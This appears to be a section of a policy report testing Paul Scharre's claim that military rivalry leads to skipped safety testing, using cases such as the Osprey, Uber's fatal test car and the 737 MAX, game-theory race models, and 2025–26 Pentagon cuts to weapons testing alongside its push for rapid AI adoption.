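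Scharre uses the F-35 to argue that a slow bureaucracy can still be careless. The programme began in 1993, took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, and had still not entered full-rate production when Scharre wrote in 2021. The Osprey also took about 25 years to develop.

He does not explain in detail why slow programmes skip steps, but GAO's work on the Osprey suggests how it happens. Testing comes late, after earlier delays have used up the schedule. The date of the production decision and its budget are harder to move, so managers make up the lost time by cutting tests. Delay also gives a programme reason to begin production early, because it then supports jobs and contracts that lawmakers want to keep.

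GAO contrasted this with successful commercial product development, where firms settle the major questions about technology, design and manufacturing before production starts. In May 2000 it had published a separate report urging the Pentagon to reduce risk by changing the development schedule of the Joint Strike Fighter, as the F-35 was then known.

The F-35 is less complete evidence for Scharre's chain than the Osprey. It shows that the Pentagon will commit to a design before testing it, but Scharre mentions no resulting accident and no foreign aircraft that the Pentagon was racing against. When the programme began, the Soviet Union had been gone for two years and China had no stealth fighter. Competition with other countries may have influenced later decisions, but his account does not establish that.

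### How far armed forces tolerate accidents

Scharre's argument also relies on the idea that armed forces tolerate accidents and so might tolerate an unreliable AI system. He writes that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents caused nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces. They caused 19% of deaths in Iraq and 16% in Afghanistan.

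The totals come from the Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths Since 2006* (2021), which runs to April 2021. It counts 5,419 accident deaths outside war operations and 494 during them. Together these 5,913 deaths make up 31.8% of the 18,571 total. About 3,600 service members died in action or of their wounds.

The figures show that military life is dangerous, but they are weak evidence of willingness to field immature weapons, because the same total includes deaths in road crashes and deaths in Ospreys. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2022 update of *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021*, 39% of accidental deaths involved vehicles, and alcohol or drugs played a part in 14%. The Pentagon's reporting rules list "accident" as a category without defining it.

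The services also do not simply accept the losses. Accidental deaths fell from more than 500 a year in 2006–2008 to fewer than 300 in each of 2016, 2018 and 2019, although the end of large deployments may account for some of the fall. But the rate of the most severe aircraft accidents was 55% higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The Pentagon has responded by setting up a task force, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* describes. Scharre says that a cluster of accidents gets the attention of senior officials, while the steady background rate does not.

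In a footnote that is more informative than the totals, he credits the US Navy submarine force's extremely low accident rate to strict procedures such as SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out. Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, during the US-Soviet nuclear arms race.

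The submarine comparison fits poorly with a simple version of his argument. Both navies faced the same rivalry, and one of them tightened its safety rules during it, so rivalry alone cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison is compatible with the narrower claim that a country trying to catch up takes more risks than one that is ahead, but the two navies also differed in money, industrial quality and secrecy.

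Scharre adds that officials often do not know how much risk they are taking. The Pentagon did not foresee 30 deaths in Ospreys and decide that the aircraft was worth them. Accident rates for a new technology are guesses, unlike those for a mature one, and an organisation under pressure can distort its own guesses. He cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger explosion, which traced the disaster partly to this kind of distortion at NASA. Officials' ignorance of the risk makes the second link in his chain less like a deliberate gamble. It also makes the third more harmful, because managers who cancel tests lose the information they need to judge whether cancelling them is safe.

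### Uber's test car

The Osprey's managers feared losing their budget, whereas companies competing to launch a product have direct rivals. Commercial accidents might therefore supply the link between competition and safety failures that the military cases lack. Scharre discusses them in only half a sentence, suggesting that competitive dynamics "may have played a role" in accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots as companies rushed to beat one another to market. His endnote cites one piece of journalism for each industry.

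For cars he cites a 2018 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg about Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving project and joined Uber's. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber over trade secrets. The article is about rivalry, but one serious accident it recounts happened within Google's own project in 2011, before Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015. According to the summary in Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case Really Was*, the article alleges that Levandowski altered the software so that the cars could take routes otherwise off limits to them, and that a Google executive was severely injured on one such drive. The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) also describes crashes and egos in the years before the lawsuit. An engineer who evades his employer's rules is a different safety problem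 from a company that hurries because a competitor is close.

The better-known accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the facts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

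Uber's system had enough time to stop. Fortune (2019), citing the Board's findings, reported that the radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for jaywalkers. Uber later told the Board that its revised software would have recognised her and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was therefore able to make these improvements, but it had put its cars on public roads before doing so.

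Uber also relied on a person behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. The Board found that the company had not recognised the risk of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Bus & Motorcoach News reported that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber clearly put an unready system into use, and a death followed. Uber and Waymo were direct competitors, and according to Fortune (2020), each argued urgently in court over how Levandowski might help or hurt its position in the market. But there is no established link between this competition and the death. The Board named causes including the operator's inattention, Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lax oversight of test cars, but not pressure from a competitor. The omission is weak evidence either way, since accident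 investigators look for failed safeguards and seldom ask why a company was in a hurry. Emails or planning documents in which Uber's managers weighed a safety step against Waymo's progress would settle the question.

If Uber hurried in order to win, it failed. By August 2020 only Waymo was selling driverless rides in the United States, and Uber had no date for offering them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

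The 737 MAX comes closest to the whole chain. Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul jet, in late 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737, which it could bring to market sooner. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

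MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and 346 people died. Scharre's term "autopilot technology" is slightly inaccurate because MCAS operated only while pilots were flying by hand. It was a conventional program that followed fixed rules, so the accidents illustrate flawed automation rather than flawed AI.

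There is direct evidence that competition with Airbus set Boeing's pace. Scharre cites a New York Times article headlined "Boeing Was 'Go, Go, Go' to Beat Airbus With the 737 Max". After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had been under tremendous financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The committee linked this pressure to efforts to cut costs, stay on schedule and keep the production line moving.

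The committee's account of testing differs from Scharre's chain in that Boeing had run the relevant trial. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. A company can therefore race to the bottom on safety without cutting its tests, if its managers set aside the results they do not like, and counting the tests it performs would miss this.

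Weak oversight contributed to the 737 MAX's problems alongside competition. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American airliners, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the committee faulted both the company and the regulator. A government has no regulator above it, so it might behave worse than Boeing did under supervision.

Competition also probably puts less pressure on a military than on Boeing. Boeing can count the sales it loses to Airbus each quarter, but the US Air Force loses no customers when China has a better drone. A military's fear of its rival should therefore be less constant and depend more on intelligence reports, which can exaggerate or miss what the rival is doing.

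### From domestic deadlines to foreign rivals

In the Osprey and F-35 programmes, American officials hurried because of domestic pressures, and in the Osprey's case people died partly as a result. Neither programme shows a foreign rival causing the hurry. Scharre words this carefully. He offers the Osprey as an example of a military pressing ahead with a capability it values, then writes that a wish to field AI before competitors "may" make militaries accept more risk. For that second claim he cites *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, rather than a weapons programme.

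One would most expect a foreign rival to cause haste in wartime. Scharre says the danger could become particularly acute then, but he gives no example. The B-29 bomber is one. Rushing because of a foreign enemy, the US Army ordered it into mass production before the first one flew in September 1942, the same step that Kendall called malpractice in the F-35. Five months later, an engine fire brought down a prototype in Seattle, killing Boeing's chief test pilot, the rest of the crew and people on the ground.

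It is less clear that the B-29 illustrates a race to the bottom. In a war, soldiers and civilians also die while a weapon is being tested, so a government that skips tests may be making a reasonable choice. A race to the bottom leaves both sides worse off, but the United States got its bomber, and nobody can show that it would have done better to wait. Wartime haste supports the first step of the argument but weakens the conclusion, because haste that would be wrong in peacetime may be right in a war.

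One reading of the domestic cases, favourable to Scharre, is that managers under pressure cut tests whatever the source of the pressure, and a frightening rival would add to it. Rivalry could also work through the budget. If Congress funds an AI system because of China and expects to see it by a certain year, the programme's managers face an ordinary funding deadline, and an auditor who looked only at the programme's records would not see the rivalry behind it.

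On the less favourable reading, deadlines alone are enough to make the Pentagon cut testing. It skipped tests on the Osprey without pressure from a rival, so it might skip them on AI systems even if it had no fear of China. A foreign threat might sometimes improve safety. The Osprey's managers had reason to hide bad results because their programme was always at risk of cancellation, and a programme that Congress considers vital to competing with China can report a failed test with less risk.

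The published cases do not contain the evidence needed to separate these readings. The most direct evidence would be a test plan written before officials became alarmed about a rival, a shorter one written afterwards, and a record of why they changed it. GAO could trace the cuts to the Osprey's testing because it had the test plans, 21 requests for waivers from operational testing requirements, and interviews with the people in charge. An auditor with the same access to a military AI programme could see whether managers cited China or the next budget as their reason for cutting tests.

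Where nobody recorded why tests were cut, the timing of the cuts would help identify the cause. Rivalry is the more likely cause if managers cut tests shortly after learning of a rival's progress, while the domestic explanation is stronger if they cut them before production decisions and budget votes. Comparing similar programmes with and without a close foreign competitor would also show how much testing is skipped without that pressure. The comparison should include programmes that kept their full test plans under heavy foreign pressure, as the Navy's submarine force kept its safety rules, because an argument based only on accidents omits them.

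Such evidence will be harder to collect for AI than for aircraft. Governments keep their assessments of rivals secret, and they often classify the performance of their own weapons. Congress, auditors and reporters could reconstruct what went wrong with the Osprey because its crashes left wreckage and deaths, but outsiders may not notice when an AI targeting or intelligence system gives a slightly wrong answer.

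## A two-country model of when rivals skip testing

Accident records don't show what a programme would have done without a rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help with the narrower question of when a state that cares only about its own interests would do better by skipping tests. The answer shows which facts matter, but not whether real governments are in that position.

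### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. Two states, A and B, are developing the same military AI system. Each can test it fully or rush it into service. Being first is worth 100 points and being second is worth nothing. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one rushes, its chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. Each state that rushes also brings a chance *p* of an accident that would lower both states' scores by 100 points.

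Suppose *p* is 20%, so that each state that rushes lowers both sides' payoffs by 20 points on average. If A rushes alone, it gets 80 − 20 = 60, and B gets 20 − 20 = 0. If both rush, each gets 50 − 20 − 20 = 10.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A rushes** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B tests, A gets 60 points by rushing and 50 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 10 by rushing and nothing by testing. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. They both rush and get 10 points each, although they would have had 50 each if both had tested. The chance of at least one accident rises from zero to 36%.

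Rushing raises a state's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, whatever its rival does, which is worth 30 points. The state's expected loss from the added accidents is 100 × *p*, so it gains by rushing as long as *p* is below 30%. The rival's accidents do not affect the decision, because a state suffers them whether or not it rushes, and a state ignores the harm its own accidents do to the rival. Rushing always leaves the two states worse off in total, because it shifts the chance of winning from one to the other and adds a risk.

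The size of the possible disaster matters too. If an accident took away 200 points instead of 100, rushing would be the better choice only when *p* was below 15%, and at 20% both states would test. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to human-level AI, reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and cancels out, so even an enormous one deters nobody. In the worked example, only the rival's accidents cancel out, because a state that tests removes its own share of the danger. Whether fear of disaster can restrain a government therefore depends partly on whether it believes its own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

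### Misjudging the danger or the rival

Governments act on what they believe *p* to be. Suppose the true figure is 40%, which makes rushing a bad choice, but A's officials think it is 10% and expect rushing to earn 20 points more than testing. If A rushes while B tests carefully, A gets 40 points instead of 50 and B gets −20, so A's error hurts B far more than it hurts A. If both governments make the same mistake, each ends up with −30.

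A government can also be wrong about its rival. Suppose A is far ahead, with a 90% chance of being first when both sides choose alike, and rushing would add only 5 points to either side's chance. The accident risk from rushing would take away 20 points, so neither rushes, and A can expect 90 points and B 10. But if A's intelligence agencies wrongly report that B is level, A thinks rushing would add 30 points to its chance, and it rushes. A then gets 95 − 20 = 75 points, B gets −15, and both run a 20% risk of an accident for a 5-point gain in A's chance of being first. Scharre described this situation in *Killer Apps*, in which a government's beliefs about its rival's progress matter more than the progress itself.

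Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give historical examples of such errors. Albert Einstein had urged Washington to work on an atomic bomb, but later wrote that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When Washington learned of its mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

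The missile case is good evidence that a false belief can speed up a weapons programme. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the figures are for missiles, not skipped tests. The United States also built more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, after it knew the truth, so the mistake can't explain most of the build-up. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

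### More teams and more information

Economists have modelled races for patents since at least 1979, but in those models a careless winner does not endanger the other competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) add a danger shared by all competitors in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They assume that several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI and that being first matters a great deal.

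Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

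They solve the model for three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The table applies their formulas with *e* set to 1 and µ set to 2, so the gap between the most and least capable teams can be up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
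|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams have more information. Teams that know nothing about their own position cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or spoil a victory they would have had anyway. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that learns its closest competitor is just behind has a reason to cut its margin of safety.

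Both results have exceptions. Extra teams always add danger when no team knows any capabilities or every team knows all of them, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own and µ is high. At µ = 10 the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

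Emery-Xu and colleagues questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their two-state model includes luck, and they call a race decisive if small advantages usually settle it. They found that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races openness is safer, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, and one that is only slightly behind has less to gain by cutting corners. They suggest that early research is usually less decisive, since nobody yet knows which efforts will succeed.

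The number of competitors also depends on whom one counts. A contest between the US and Chinese governments has two, but a contest among the two countries' AI companies has many more and is more dangerous under most of these assumptions.

### When one side is far ahead

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leading team be safer. When every team's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would gain too little from cutting its own precautions to justify the extra risk. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.4 gives the leader a safety level of 0.4 and therefore a 60% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets it be completely safe. The policy argument that a lead would let the United States take more precautions relies on the same reasoning.

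The worked example reached a similar result, but only by assuming that rushing adds 5 points for the laggard as well as for the leader. A more common assumption in this literature is that rushing multiplies a state's odds of winning. In an even race, rushing raises a state's chance from 50% to 80%, which multiplies its odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. The same multiplier raises a leader's chance from 90% to about 97%, a gain of 7 points, and a laggard's from 10% to about 31%, a gain of 21 points. At *p* = 20%, the leader would still prefer to test, but the laggard would just find it worthwhile to rush. The leader's chance would then fall to 69%, and it too could gain 21 points by rushing.

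In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They found that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. When the gap is large, the leader may pause while the laggard races on.

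Their formulas show how wide that range can be. In one case, the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The leader then pauses, whatever its rival does, if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be roughly 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard does not. The work is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The authors based their 15% estimate on surveys of AI researchers.

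*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the most detailed treatment of relative position. It models two states, each with a level of knowledge about a technology of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

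Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse for each state than losing. They measure enmity by how much a state loses from coming second. Where the model has several equilibria, they study the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe rivals who settle on the safest equilibrium.

They compare a tie with a race in which one state is a level behind. The answer depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's basic version works:

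- If enmity is low enough or the basic version poor enough, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- In a middle range, the laggard holds back while it is behind. The risk rises if it catches up, because then both states deploy.
- If enmity is high and the basic version works well, the laggard deploys what it has. The risk falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version that it understands better.

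They prove this pattern for cases in which well-understood versions carry little risk, cutting-edge versions carry an intermediate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and numerical calculations gave similar results over a wide range of other values. They note that risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help it.

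The effect of a lead on safety therefore depends on its size and on the rival. A very large lead can make both sides take less risk. A moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival may be more dangerous than no lead. In the worst cases, the leader also takes more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone should try to widen or close a gap. They think reducing enmity may be more effective, since higher enmity never lowered the risk in their model.

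They also found that safety research can raise the overall risk, because states may deploy a technology they had been holding back once it becomes somewhat safer. With enmity at 0.3, for example, the laggard stays out if each use of the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 17%. Below that figure, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Similarly, in the worked example, neither state rushes at *p* = 35%, and each gets 50 points. If engineers bring *p* down to 25%, both rush, each gets nothing on average, and the chance of at least one accident jumps from zero to 44%. Further improvements do help, and if *p* fell close to zero, both states would be nearly as well off as they were at 35%.

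This result is awkward for Scharre, whose first remedy is more money for safety research. It does not apply to red-teaming that shows a system is more dangerous than its owners thought, because owners who learn this are less willing to rush.

### What the models leave out

The models leave out domestic politics by treating each state as one person with one set of interests. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to an exception by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster, which they link to whether a state is a democracy. But the models include no officials with budgets to defend. Suppose that in the example where A is far ahead, the official in charge also values meeting a funding deadline at 20 points. That official now gains 25 points by rushing and loses 20, so A rushes even though no rival is close. The Osprey's managers were under this kind of pressure, and a longer lead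 over China would not relieve it.

In the worked example the states choose once. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to rush in every later round if the other rushes. A state that rushes first gains 10 points in that round and loses 40 in every later round. The threat keeps both states testing if each values the next round at least 20% as much as the present one. If rushing goes unnoticed for two rounds instead of one, that threshold rises to about 45%.

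Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If the danger of outrunning safety research is low, both firms race. If it is high, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In that middle range, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. States can therefore escape the dilemma by watching each other, but only if cheating now could hurt them in later rounds. A government that expects the first system to decide everything has no such reason for restraint.

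Many military accidents kill people on the side that caused them. Stafford and colleagues cite the rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Suppose that each accident in the worked example harms only the state that caused it. Both states still rush, because each was already ignoring the harm to its rival, but each now gets 30 points instead of 10. Stafford and colleagues extended their model to such private risks and found that their main results still held, although a state no longer has a reason to deploy early just to stop its rival from causing a disaster.

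A rushed system may also fail when its owner needs it. If that happens one time in five and the rival then wins, rushing alone wins only 64% of the time instead of 80%. The gain falls to 14 points, less than the 20-point loss from accidents, and both states test. A race to the bottom therefore needs systems that are unsafe but still good enough to win with. A hacking tool that spreads out of control meets that condition more easily than a drone that crashes.

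In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states are simply given their capability. Stafford and colleagues let states learn, but only by chance and at a fixed rate. None of these models includes the risks a state might take to get ahead, and this omission affects how much we can conclude from the result about large leads.

Suppose A and B start level and compete in two rounds, with *p* at 20% throughout. The first round decides who gets a commanding lead. The second is the lopsided race in which neither rushes, and the leader can expect 90 points and the laggard 10, so the lead is worth 80 points. Rushing in the first round raises a state's chance of getting the lead by 30 percentage points, which is worth 24 points and outweighs the 20-point loss from accident risk. Both states therefore rush in the first round, with a 36% chance of at least one accident,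 and begin to test only in the second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader does not always slow down. If safety research is too far behind, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the danger in the meantime.

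## The Pentagon's push for speed in 2025 and 2026

The governments in these models weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of coming second. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same comparison in a written order, telling the US armed forces that moving too slowly was the greater danger. His order makes it possible to check Scharre's prediction that talk of a race leads militaries to cut testing.

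### Hegseth's AI directive

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He used similar words in a speech at SpaceX that month, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

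Hegseth did not define alignment, a word AI researchers use for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant that, he was asking commanders to accept systems that may not do what they want. The order makes explicit the acceptance of risk that Scharre had feared in 2021. Michael Griffin, whom Scharre criticised in 2019, had only failed to show concern for the dangers. Hegseth mentioned them but ranked them second, which gives programme managers clearer permission to take those risks. He also wrote of "the AI arms race", the term Scharre had tried to retire.

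Hegseth claimed that the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces, and he treated that lead as a reason to go faster. He gave no estimate of its size. In most of the models, a state that is far ahead gains little by rushing.

His main orders came with deadlines:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI work, must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.
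- Seven "pace-setting" projects had six months to give a first demonstration. One would build AI agents for battle management, up to and including the steps of an attack. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use".

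Testing appears in the directive mainly as an obstacle. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the causes of delay, although the testing item on its own could mean helping testers finish sooner. He also wanted officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

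He also told the AI office to measure how quickly the lead projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and effect on missions. He did not ask the office to count failures or accidents. This gives managers of AI projects an incentive like the one that led to shorter tests of the Osprey.

### The cuts to the testing office

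Seven months before the directive, Hegseth had shrunk the office that oversees weapons testing, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. After the Marana crash, its director explained why testers had not expected the Osprey to roll.

Hegseth's Department of Defense memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and end contractors' support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

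Sources disagree about the office's size before the cuts. The Washington Times (2025) reported a staff of 94, of whom 82 were civilians. The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the earlier number of authorised posts at 126. By these figures, the office initially lost 63% to 76% of its civilians and was still 45% to 64% smaller after a partial recovery.

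The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancelled projects. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. When the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

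The reorganisation closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies but created new units for cyber and space. Military Times reported that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast route for buying prototypes and new equipment. The pathway lies outside the office's formal mandate, and staff there worried that the services could use it to avoid legally required tests. The office might never oversee a military AI system bought this way.

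Mark Cancian, who worked with the testing office while at the Pentagon, told reporters that the cuts made him nervous. According to t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, he did not expect American weapons to stop working but thought some faults might go unnoticed until combat. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and now an engineering professor, called the office the last hurdle before a technology goes into use. She feared that new systems would reach troops sooner and be less safe or effective than their makers promised. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

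### The remaining rules for military AI

The Pentagon also has six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which include monitoring systems after deployment. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, asking one official about each. According to KJZZ, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. One survey of ten officials can't show whether the January directive made matters worse.

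In February, the division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the shortage, but had not done so by 22 October.

The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the tenets, because they are guidance, but it cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. Hegseth made the same distinction in 2025, when he eliminated the testing office's "non-statutory" functions and kept the statutory ones. The safeguards required by law are therefore the most likely to survive, but few of them apply to fast software purchases.

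Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped to draft, sets the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 it still required reviews to ensure that commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That month, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

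In his memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to implement "rigorous" measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. He asked for common testing methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range. These orders could strengthen testing if agencies have the staff to carry them out, but the testing office says it lacks the staff for its current work.

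### Rivalry, cost and bureaucracy

| Decision | Date | Reasons officials gave | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to the testing office | May 2025 | Efficiency, savings, faster delivery | None |
| AI directive | January 2026 | A race for dominance, bureaucratic barriers | "Adversaries" |
| New targeting doctrine | April 2026 | Faster warfare, rivals' AI | "Adversaries", in the published extracts |
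| Trump's memorandum | June 2026 | Bureaucracy, reliance on single suppliers, rivals' AI | "Competitors" |

None of these texts names China in its public wording. Officials probably had China in mind when they wrote of adversaries and competitors, but those words could also refer to Russia and Iran, and American forces had been fighting Iran.

Rivalry explains the testing cuts least well. Hegseth made them four months after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, so he could have been reacting to China. But he mentioned no rival, and the test office's branches cover air, land, naval, space and cyber warfare, where DeepSeek's model changed little. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he presented the decision as a way to save money. Yet the $300 million in savings is about 0.03% of the Pentagon's request for 2026, and the department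 later asked for far more. His dislike of bureaucracy, which appears in both the 2025 memo and the AI directive, probably explains more than the savings do.

The best evidence that rivalry is pushing the Pentagon towards riskier uses of AI is its revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters read and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare, together with adversaries' advances in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It describes an expected shift from humans starting each action to AI starting actions while humans monitor it. Scharre's idea of an arms race in speed rests on the same reasoning.

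However, the passage describes a possible future. The drafters also warned against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Officials who want to remove rules for other reasons can also use talk of a race to justify it. One who already thinks testing wastes time, for example, can cite competition with China to win the argument. Testing would suffer whatever the motive, but better relations with Beijing might help only if the government feared losing. They would do little to restore a testing office that officials cut because they saw it as bureaucracy.

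### Speed as a safety measure

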